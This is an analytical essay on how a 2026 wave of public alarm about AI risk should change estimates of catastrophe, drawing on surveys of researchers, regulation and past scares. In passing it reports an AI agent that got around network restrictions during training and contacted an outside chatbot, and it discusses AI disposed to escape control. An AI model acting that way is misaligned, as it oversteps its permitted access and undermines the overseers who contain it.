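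Grace agreed that people tend to be less cautious when others are watching, but she found no single moment at which it became acceptable to worry about the ozone layer, climate change or nuclear weapons. Evidence built up, discussion grew, and a few people risked embarrassment before the rest. If she is right, the public can respond to a real danger without any alarm, which makes long silence somewhat better evidence of safety than Yudkowsky allowed. It also means the researcher should consider the years of gradually rising concern before September 2026, not only the month when it peaked.

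### The press and COVID-19

China locked down the city of Wuhan on January 23, 2020, and a week later the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The Western press covered both events heavily, but much of the coverage was reassuring. BuzzFeed News told its readers to worry about the flu instead. On February 1 the Washington Post ran a piece headlined "Get a grippe, America", which said flu was the bigger threat for now.

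This was true at the time, when the United States had fewer than ten confirmed cases of the new virus and millions of cases of flu. But an epidemic that doubles every four days grows about a thousandfold in forty days, so the number of cases on February 1 was a poor guide to the number in April. The World Health Organization later estimated that almost 15 million more people than normal died worldwide in 2020 and 2021.

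When the press noticed this danger depends on how attention is measured. The press was already publishing many articles about it in January, but the coverage mostly became worried in late February and March, when hospitals in northern Italy were filling up and anyone could read the case counts. Anyone comparing this with AI risk also has to choose whether to measure the number of articles or how worried they are.

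In April 2020 Scott Alexander argued that reporters covering the coronavirus had been wrong to treat an unproven danger as no danger at all. He didn't fault them for making a bad prediction, because good forecasters had done badly too. On February 20, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, which there were. But he thought a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic should have been the headline. His point applies to anyone who reads the news for evidence, since an article can report that experts see no cause for panic even when those experts think disaster is 10% likely.

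Reporters had reasons to be calm when COVID-19 appeared. The SARS outbreak of 2003 was front-page news around the world but killed fewer than 800 people. After several such scares, a sensible editor might have mistaken COVID-19 for another false alarm.

### No agreed set of comparisons

To estimate the two rates for AI risk, a researcher needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to learn from. The logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that anything belongs to countless classes at once. Concern about AI risk, for example, can be grouped with fears about new technologies, warnings from inside an industry, and predictions of the end of the world.

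Sceptics understandably point out that predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong. This shows that people often make such predictions without good reason, so it gives some idea of how often unreal dangers attract attention. But the record would look the same even if world-ending dangers were fairly common, because no one would be around to record a correct prediction. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often real dangers attract attention.

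Swine flu and COVID-19 are probably the closest comparisons. In both cases specialists inferred from small early signs a catastrophe that nobody could yet see, as people worried about AI are doing. The swine flu alarm was false, and the COVID-19 alarm was correct but late. An important difference from AI risk is that everyone knew pandemics happen and roughly how many people the 1918 one had killed. Lead and mercury are more distant comparisons, since doctors could examine the victims. The smoke-filled room experiment is a reasonable model of laboratory colleagues watching each other's reactions, but a poor model of newspapers, which gain readers by raising the alarm.

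People on each side tend to choose the comparison class that suits them. A researcher who can't decide between two classes can average their rates. Suppose that in one class 60% of real dangers and 30% of unreal ones attract attention, that in the other both rates are 60%, and that she gives the two classes equal weight. The average rates are 60% for real dangers and 45% for unreal ones, so wide attention should raise her estimate of the chance that a danger is real from 10% to about 13%.

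To get better rates, researchers would need a list of proposed dangers made before anyone knew which would reach the news. They would then have to follow all of them long enough to learn which were real. That could take a very long time, since Hansen and Tickner had decades of research and still could not settle 32 of their 88 cases.

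## How attention can change the danger it is about

Past alarms are also hard to learn from because people sometimes prevent the dangers they notice. Scientists warned that chemicals in fridges and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to phase the chemicals out, and the worst damage never happened. Someone who judged warnings only by the disasters that followed might call this a false alarm.

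In the earlier example, 33 of 100 proposed dangers attracted wide attention, and six of the 33 were real. If the attention led people to avert three of the six, only three of the 33, or 9%, would have ended in disaster. A researcher who started with a 10% probability that each danger was real would conclude that attention is no evidence of danger, even though the public was twice as likely to notice a real danger as an unreal one and prevented half of the real ones it noticed.

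### Two numbers behind one estimate

The researcher's 10% depends on what people do as well as on the technology. She can split it into the chance that advanced AI is dangerous by default, meaning that it would cause the catastrophe if nobody took further precautions, and the chance that society then fails to avert the catastrophe:

20% × 50% = 10%.

The 20% is the product of two numbers from her original estimate, the 80% chance that advanced AI arrives in time and the 25% chance that it is then disposed to escape control.

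News of danger and news of society's response can exactly offset each other. If September's attention leads her to raise the chance that AI is dangerous by default to 25% and lower the chance of a failed response to 40%, the product is still 10%. A colleague who asked only for her overall estimate would miss both changes.

These changes can affect what she does. Research that takes one percentage point off the default danger used to lower her overall estimate by 0.5 points and now lowers it by 0.4. Policy work that takes one point off the chance of failure used to lower it by 0.2 points and now lowers it by 0.25. She has more reason than before to work on policy, even though her overall estimate hasn't changed.

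The default danger could also rise to 25% because attention makes AI more dangerous, for instance by encouraging companies to race. Her overall estimate would again be 10%, but she would have a reason to want less publicity. She would not have that reason if the attention had only taught her that AI was more dangerous than she thought.

### Will society respond?

Many stories about AI catastrophe leave governments out. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, called this the assumption of an inattentive humanity and argued against it. In one story he criticised, AI systems cause a series of frightening accidents that people forget as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had commented that people would react far more strongly, and Barnett agreed. Unlike a familiar oil spill, an accident with a new and poorly understood technology would make people expect worse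 ones.

The essay came out in November 2023, just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. Governments were already acting while AI was fairly harmless and had little effect on the economy, so Barnett expected stricter rules as it became more powerful. He thought people often plan ahead and listen to experts, that AI would improve visibly over years, and that people naturally want to survive. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

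He thought that if strong regulation was likely anyway, people worried about AI should spend less effort on raising the alarm and more on making the rules good, though he didn't claim that existing policies were enough. He pointed to a 1998 American copyright law that banned breaking digital locks even when the copying itself was legal. Critics think it discouraged research on cryptography without doing much to stop piracy.

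For a researcher who accepted this argument in 2023, the events of September 2026 were good news only if the response was stronger or came earlier than she had expected.

In the LessWrong discussion of *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, one commenter objected that these policies did not "just happen", because people worried about AI risk had worked hard for them. If those people relied on society to respond by default, society might respond less. Another commenter noted that China, where such worries had less influence, had still regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, and that the European Union had drafted its AI Act before AI risk was widely known. This commenter also thought that concern about catastrophe had shaped key parts of Biden's order. Attention to AI risk may therefore influence what the rules cover more than whether governments make any.

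On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett also posted the essay, Harrison Durland asked how often political talk leads to action. He feared that governments would delay or weaken the rules, or aim them at lesser harms. He had some reason to, since President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Another commenter thought specialists had earlier seen governments ignore a danger that seemed obvious and wrongly concluded that they were incapable, when officials may not have understood the evidence yet.

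The most important disagreement is about how hard the danger is to avert. One LessWrong commenter wrote that "little short of a Stop" would make him much less alarmed, because nobody understands AI systems as well as engineers understand other risky projects. Barnett acknowledged that his disagreement with people who wanted a pause often came down to how hard it is to make AI safe.

Suppose that good regulation would avert an easy danger, but only a worldwide halt would avert a hard one. Suppose also that after September, two researchers raise their estimates of the chance of good regulation from 50% to 80% and of a halt from 5% to 10%. Both put the chance that AI is dangerous by default at 20%.

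| If AI is dangerous by default, she thinks the danger is | Chance of failure | Her estimate of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to avert (80% likely) | 59%, then 34% | 11.8%, then 6.8% |
| Hard to avert (80% likely) | 86%, then 76% | 17.2%, then 15.2% |

They agree completely about what governments will do, but one lowers her estimate by five points and the other by two.

### How attention could backfire

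Attention can make a good response less likely if it turns the danger into a partisan issue. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had alarmed its users, argues in favour of further scares because they change minds, but warns against repeating the history of climate change. Citing a 2013 paper by the political scientist Deborah Guber, it says that half of the public became substantially more sceptical of human-caused warming even as the evidence and expert opinion converged. The essay says the causes are unclear, but suggests that people gain socially from sharing the beliefs of those around them, so arguments for those beliefs come to mind more easily.

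American opinion on AI risk shows some signs of a similar split. In an autumn 2026 poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Trump has called the warnings a hoax. Earlier YouGov surveys found that liberals had grown more worried since 2023, while conservatives' level of worry had stayed about the same.

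However, unlike climate sceptics, conservatives have not become less worried, and most Republicans want regulation. In Georgia, 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) that the government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to the companies. The parties differ more over what they would give up to regulate AI. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) reports that respondents to the POLITICO survey were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead.

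Alarm may also make people's views on regulation more political. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that these views were more closely tied to politics among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity. This doesn't show that alarm caused the difference, since people with strong political views may be quicker to see risks.

Party division would matter even after the Democrats' large victory in November. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to help. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

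Warnings about powerful AI may also encourage people to build it. Someone who hears that a machine could outwit humanity may conclude that whoever builds it will be extremely rich or powerful. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in building human-level AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also says that writing about AI doom inspired Altman to found the company.

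That is good evidence that publicity once increased competition, but the publicity reached a few wealthy technologists when one new company could change the field. By September 2026 the largest technology companies were already competing and already knew that AI might be powerful. Governments might still react by racing. According to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Trump considers the industry critical for global competition and for the stock market. But he held this view before the alarm, which was followed by talks with China as well as calls to stay ahead of China.

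Attention can also come too early. If no catastrophe has happened by 2030, politicians who spoke out in 2026 may look foolish and be slower to speak out again, much as SARS left editors calm about COVID-19. This seems less likely if AI keeps improving, because people would have new reasons to worry.

### What changed in 2026

Public attention was only one of several causes of the measures that companies and American authorities took or proposed.

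| Measure | Main causes | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Incidents with its own AI agents | Nobody |
| White House accord | Incidents and public alarm | Nobody |
| California and New York laws | Earlier concern about AI | Large AI developers |
| New chip export rule | National security | Companies dealing in advanced chips |
| Local limits on data centres | Mostly water, electricity and quality of life | Companies building data centres |
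| Safety bills in Congress | Incidents and public alarm | Nobody yet |

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That was three weeks before Coxon resigned, so the September wave can't have caused the pause. OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the wider pause to an agent that got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI might have been slower to stop if nobody had been watching, but both pauses followed failures in its own systems, and the company kept the right to decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

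The White House accord is easier to trace to public attention, since Trump signed it while dismissing the danger. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October to report incidents.

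The accord had no official deadlines for its main goals until December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies then agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They would also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date. These promises are more precise than September's, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding.

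State laws do bind companies. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the rules, reports that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The governors of California and New York signed their laws in 2025, well before the September alarm. The 2023 wave of attention may have contributed to these laws, since California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. If laws usually follow public attention by two or three years, it is too early to know what the 2026 wave will produce.

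Some binding measures had little to do with fear of extinction. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. Lau and colleagues describe the rule as part of a wider dispute over chip sales, which grew after a spying scandal involving the head of Nvidia.

Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking about catastrophe. In the Georgia poll, people who opposed new data centres mostly mentioned the environment, local quality of life, water and electricity. Their opposition could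 still slow AI development, so a researcher who thinks slower development is safer should take that into account when she estimates society's chance of failure.

The bills in Congress would go much further than the accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow officials to limit how fast a company's models improve. This draft could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

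Public attention probably helped these bills along. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and states were passing laws. The proposals also became more favourable to the states. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but none of the three later bills would override stronger state laws. In early December, however, Congress had no clear agreement on what a final law should contain. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if it passed in June 2027, they would start in December 2028.

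How far the researcher should lower her 50% chance of failure therefore depends a good deal on Congress. Suppose that before September she saw a 20% chance of a strong federal law in time, and thought society would fail 30% of the time with such a law and 55% of the time without one:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 55% = 50%.

If she now puts the chance of such a law at 40%, the chance of failure falls to 45%. For the chance of failure to fall to 40%, she would have to think the law 60% likely. That seems too optimistic, because the three bills have only one Republican sponsor between them and Trump resists anything that might hold the industry back. If she also raises the chance that AI is dangerous by default to 25%, her overall estimate is 25% × 45%, or just over 11%.

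## What has happened to researchers' beliefs

Few AI researchers have published an estimate of AI risk, and fewer have published a second one, so it is hard to tell whether the alarm of September 2026 changed their minds. The best evidence about the effect of earlier waves of attention comes from Katja Grace's group AI Impacts, which has asked large numbers of researchers nearly the same questions since 2016.

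### Four surveys

AI Impacts tries to survey everyone who has recently published at leading AI venues. It covered two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and has covered six venues since 2023. Respondents say when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also estimate the probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe, which is close to this report's definition of AI risk.

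| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median estimate of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The Hungarian financial site Portfolio.hu reported the 2024 results and gives 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 survey, but the difference is too small to matter.

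The 5% for 2016 comes from a slightly different question, because AI Impacts didn't yet ask directly about extinction. Respondents divided 100% among five possible outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, the worst of which was "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*, Grace said the median for this outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

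AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some good reasons to doubt that worried people were more likely to reply, which is a concern when response rates are this low. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median answer as everyone else, 5%.

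Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, however, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws from. This would make the results less useful for understanding September 2026, when most of the warnings came from people at those companies.

The surveys also sample different people each time, so if the median rises, people may have changed their minds or more worried people may have joined the field. One exception is *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a 2019 survey that recontacted some of the people who had answered in 2016. Surveying the same people just before and just after a wave of attention could distinguish the two explanations.

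### What changed in 2023

The 2022 survey ended in early August, and the next one began in October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the letter calling for a pause, the statement on extinction and the first Senate hearings all came between the two. The year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved thirteen years closer, from 2060 to 2047, after moving only one year in the previous six.

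Publicity may explain much of the change in researchers' forecasts. The forecasts had hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, when the public was paying little attention, despite impressive progress that included GPT-3 and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Grace named ChatGPT and the attention around it as the most obvious cause of the change. Its size surprised her, since one might expect experts to know already what language models could do. She suggested that AI is a large field whose members don't always follow each other's work. Or researchers may partly go by what everyone else seems to expect, a form of herding that might well be reasonable, in which case a shift in public opinion could have moved them all at once.

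AI improved and attracted more attention at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed researchers' beliefs. The release of ChatGPT comes closest to separating their effects. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022, so the release mostly showed specialists how many people wanted to use a chatbot like it. But GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was clearly more capable. A researcher who had seen no press coverage could have tried it and brought her forecast forward by a decade.

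The small change between 2016 and 2022 doesn't prove much either, because people should change their forecasts only when events differ from what they expected. Of the 18 tasks AI Impacts asked about in 2016, researchers in the later surveys expected 15 to take longer than the 2016 respondents had thought and only three to come sooner. Researchers had apparently seen the progress and had already expected at least that much.

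Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less in 2023 than the forecast for all tasks together. On average, researchers expected AI to be able to do the 32 tasks that were in both surveys just one year earlier than they had before, and for 11 of those tasks they expected a later date. So it looks as if they had become more excited about AI in general without changing their minds much about particular tasks, as one might expect if news coverage had influenced them.

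Part of this contrast arises because researchers already expected most of the tasks within a few years. If they expected a task in 2032 when asked in 2022, and in 2031 when asked in 2023, the wait fell from ten years to eight, or by a fifth. The wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for the automation of every occupation fell from 142 years to 93, both by a little over a third. General forecasts still moved more than those for particular tasks, but the difference is smaller as a share of the wait than when measured as thirteen years against one.

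These numbers also depend heavily on how AI Impacts asked the question. In 2023, people who named the year by which the probability would reach 50% put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for particular years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts used both wordings in both surveys, so the change over time is probably real. But since the wording of a question can shift answers by 17 years, a year of headlines could perhaps account for the 13-year change between surveys.

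### The estimate that stayed the same

If the public attention of 2023 changed researchers' beliefs, the change should appear in their estimates of extinction risk, since the letters and hearings were about extinction. The median estimate was 5% both before and afterwards. On the question about good and bad outcomes, Grace recalled that slightly fewer people gave the worst outcome a probability of 10% or more. Researchers' views on progress in AI did change, and Grace found this contrast curious because one would expect them to have firmer views about progress than about AI's effects on society.

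The survey asked only for the total, so greater fear of AI and greater hope of a government response may have cancelled each other out. Three worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study did lower their estimates because of growing public interest.

Researchers' support for work on AI safety followed a similar pattern. In 2016, 49% wanted society to give it a higher priority. AI Impacts found that the share was 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, so it barely changed over the busiest year of publicity. It was 72% in 2024. Nearly all of the increase came between 2016 and 2022, when the public took little interest in the subject.

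### The rise in 2024

The median estimate of AI risk doubled from 5% to 10% in the 2024 survey. AI Impacts published this result in September 2026, during the alarm, but the researchers had answered 21 months earlier, so their answers were not a reaction to it. Portfolio.hu reasonably concluded that experts' concern was measurable long before the wave of news.

In December 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity, the lowest of the YouGov readings described earlier. So researchers' median estimate held steady during a year of great publicity and rose during a quiet one. This is evidence against the view that researchers simply absorb the public mood. It doesn't rule out a delayed effect, since someone who first heard the arguments in 2023 may have needed a year to accept them.

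The doubling of the median also makes the change look larger than it was. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the average answer in 2023 as 16.2%, and Portfolio.hu gives the 2024 average as 18.3%. The median jumped because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 48 of 100 respondents say 10% or more and the other 52 say 5%, the median is 5%. If three of the 52 then switch to 10%, the median becomes 10%, but the average rises by only 0.15 points.

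The real figures were close to that tipping point. In 2024, taking three versions of the question together, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. In 2023, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question.

A change in who replied could also explain some of the rise, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. Suppose that 46 of every 100 respondents in 2023 were worried, meaning they said 10% or more, and that a third of people like these 100 didn't reply in 2024. If 12 of the worried and 21 of the less worried dropped out, 34 of the remaining 67 would be worried, which is 51%. This would require the less worried to be only about one and a half times as likely to drop out as the worried, though there is no evidence that they were.

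Together, the surveys suggest that researchers became more worried between 2023 and 2024, by perhaps two percentage points on average. Many must have changed their minds by more than that, in one direction or the other, but an average doesn't show these individual changes.

### Why nobody has measured September 2026

AI Impacts has not yet published a survey that covers 2026. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a newer poll in which more than half of the AI researchers polled wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% preferred slower progress, but the difference may not mean that the alarm changed many minds.

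That comparison doesn't work because different people answered the newer poll, and they answered a different question. AI Impacts had asked its respondents what pace of worldwide progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% chose a faster pace. The newer poll can't show a change in opinion on its own, however large its majority.

Views on how fast AI should progress are a poor substitute for estimates of its danger. About 35% preferred slower progress in 2023, nearly the same share as in 2024, although the median risk estimate doubled in between. Grace pointed out that many people who fear a catastrophe don't favour slowing down, often because they worry about who would win the race instead.

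The wording of a survey question can make AI researchers look very worried about existential risk or hardly worried at all. Portfolio.hu mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. A person can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about deepfakes day to day.

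The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same experts repeatedly, which is a much better way to detect a change. Its spring 2026 results, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, predate the September alarm and cover the pace of progress. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, while the median member of the public expected this only in 2037. If experts had been copying the public's forecasts, they would have moved their dates later, though the press may have influenced them in other ways.

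### An evening at Harvard

People's estimates can change for many reasons between surveys taken a year apart, so it helps to compare estimates from before and after a single event. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

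About 180 people attended the event. Kestin and Soares asked them before and after it for the probability of extinction or something similarly bad, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 people raised their estimate, six lowered it and the rest kept it the same. How much people changed their estimates depended heavily on how much they had already heard about the subject.

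| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing at all.)

This is what we would expect if people respond to arguments rather than to being around worried people. Only the newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time. All the groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with people who knew more.

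The expert row deserves very little weight. Two of the ten people moved down and eight didn't move. If people who change their answers are equally likely to move up or down, there is a one in four chance that two who change will both move down. "Expert level" was also people's own description of how much they had heard about the arguments, so it doesn't mean that they built AI systems for a living.

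There are other reasons for caution. Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote the study and has spent years trying to convince people of the talk's thesis. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and its median estimate was ten times that of the researchers surveyed in 2023. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand, and someone who had just been impressed by a new argument might well remember having known less than they did.

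An hour of argument also made people more confident, raising their average from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Confidence rose most among those who had heard only a little beforehand, and they became more worried too. Something similar may have happened to many readers in September 2026, but most AI safety researchers had already heard a lot.

### When a newspaper went on strike

The press could also influence what researchers notice. A strike in 1978 allowed an unusually clean test of this in medicine. It stopped the New York Times from reaching readers for about three months, but staff kept preparing an undistributed "edition of record". David Phillips and colleagues realised that this edition showed which medical studies the paper would have publicised.

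A 1991 study in the New England Journal of Medicine examined whether coverage in the New York Times affected how often scientists cited the journal's articles. When the Times was publishing normally, articles it covered received 72.8% more citations in their first year than similar articles it ignored. The coverage itself seems to have caused the difference, rather than the newspaper's skill at picking important research, because articles the Times picked during a strike, when nobody could read the paper, got no more citations than the rest.

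No comparable strike separated attention to AI from progress in AI in 2023, but the study still makes it hard to believe that news coverage has no effect on specialists. They read newspapers too, and a journalist's article may help them remember a paper or be the only reason they hear of it.

Researchers can cite a study without believing it. A scientist who learns of good evidence from a newspaper should respond to the evidence. If the headlines of 2023 led some AI researchers to read the arguments about AI risk for the first time, any change of mind that followed was in one sense an effect of publicity, but it was also ordinary learning.

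AI Impacts found that in 2023, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject had a median estimate of about 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. If the thinking caused the difference, and publicity got everybody to do some, the median could rise by about four points without anyone deferring to the public. Grace warned that the causation may run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

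### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Outside pressure may also change what scientists write without their noticing. In the 2015 paper *Seepage*, Stephan Lewandowsky, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that this had happened to climate scientists. People who denied global warming had claimed for years that it stopped in 1998. Climate scientists rejected the claim, but many began to write about a "pause" or "hiatus" in warming. *Seepage* argued that the slowdown was no more unusual than earlier fluctuations, which nobody had called pauses.

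Lewandowsky and colleagues proposed three psychological explanations. Scientists whom critics call alarmist may play down their findings to avoid fitting the description. A small, loud group can make its view seem more common than it is, and other people may then wrongly believe that their own private view is unusual, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. People also tend to think propaganda works on others but not on them, so they don't guard against it.

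The paper didn't measure whether anybody's beliefs changed. Scientists can have good scientific reasons to study a short-term slowdown in warming, and hardly any of those who wrote about the "pause" stopped believing in global warming. Their choice of words and topics may have changed, so the paper is better evidence that pressure affects how scientists talk than that it affects what they think.

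AI researchers have faced pressure both to worry about extinction and to dismiss it. By late September 2026, in at least some circles, those who dismissed the risk had to justify their views more than those who feared it.

AI researchers can be wrong about what their colleagues believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, asked 480 people who work on language technology for their views on disputed claims and for their guesses about how many of their colleagues would agree. One claim was that building larger systems with existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, but respondents guessed on average that 47% would. They probably overestimated because they mostly heard from colleagues who believed in scale.

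In the same survey, conducted six months before ChatGPT's release, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That would have surprised many people outside the field, and perhaps many researchers too, since few of them said it in public.

A wave of attention can correct researchers' mistakes about what their colleagues believe. Suppose a researcher's own estimate of the risk is 5%, and she assumes that her colleagues' estimates average 1%. If she gives their average the same weight as her own estimate, she ends up at 3%. Then hundreds of them sign a letter, or she reads a survey, and she realises that their average is nearer 15%. Her estimate should rise to 10%, even if none of them has changed their mind. This correction can happen only once, because by the time the next letter comes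 out she already knows what her colleagues think.

### Changed minds or new willingness to speak

Within two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected warnings from nine AI experts. They are unlikely to have all reconsidered the evidence in that time. Most had probably held these views for a while and now had an occasion to express them.

The survey results put a rough limit on how much of a rise in public warnings could come from more researchers being worried. The number of warnings depends on how many researchers are worried and how many of those speak up. In December 2024, about half of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey already put the risk at 10% or more, so that share can at most double. If ten times as many researchers warn of a 10% risk as did two years earlier, growth in the number of worried researchers can explain at most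 a factor of two. The remaining factor of at least five must come from a greater willingness to speak up, or to report what researchers say.

Suppose there are 10,000 researchers, half of them are worried, and one in 500 of the worried researchers gives a public warning. That makes ten warnings. If the share who are worried rises from 50% to 60%, there will be twelve. If the share stays at 50% but one in 50 is now willing to speak, there will be a hundred. An outsider who counts warnings is therefore mostly measuring how willing worried researchers are to speak publicly.

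The two explanations call for different responses. Someone who knew the survey results in August 2026 should hardly react to the news that many researchers see a 10% risk. But someone who had assumed that researchers seldom voiced worry because they weren't worried should react a good deal, because she has learned that she misunderstood their silence.

Several of those who spoke in September gave figures in line with researchers' anonymous answers in 2024. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, he called that number "ridiculously high". The median answer in the 2024 survey was also 10%. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is ordinary by the same comparison.

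Nanda was speaking in a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade interviewed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of the interviews. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said that a superintelligent AI would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

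Palisade admits that these people are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and many had worked on safety teams. One of them, Jeffrey Ladish, founded Palisade. So the series is good evidence that some well-informed people hold these views, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

It also doesn't show that any of them had become more worried. Kokotajlo was already worried before the events of 2026, since he told the New York Times in 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. For most of the others there is no earlier figure to compare, and someone who says "50%" for the first time on camera may have believed it for years or only for days.

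### The reasons researchers give

When researchers report a change of mind, their reasons are some evidence of whether attention played a part. Geoffrey Hinton, whose change was among the most dramatic, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He was impressed by what large language models could do and had come to suspect that digital systems learn better than brains in some respects. He had these reasons before most of the publicity, a fair amount of which he caused himself.

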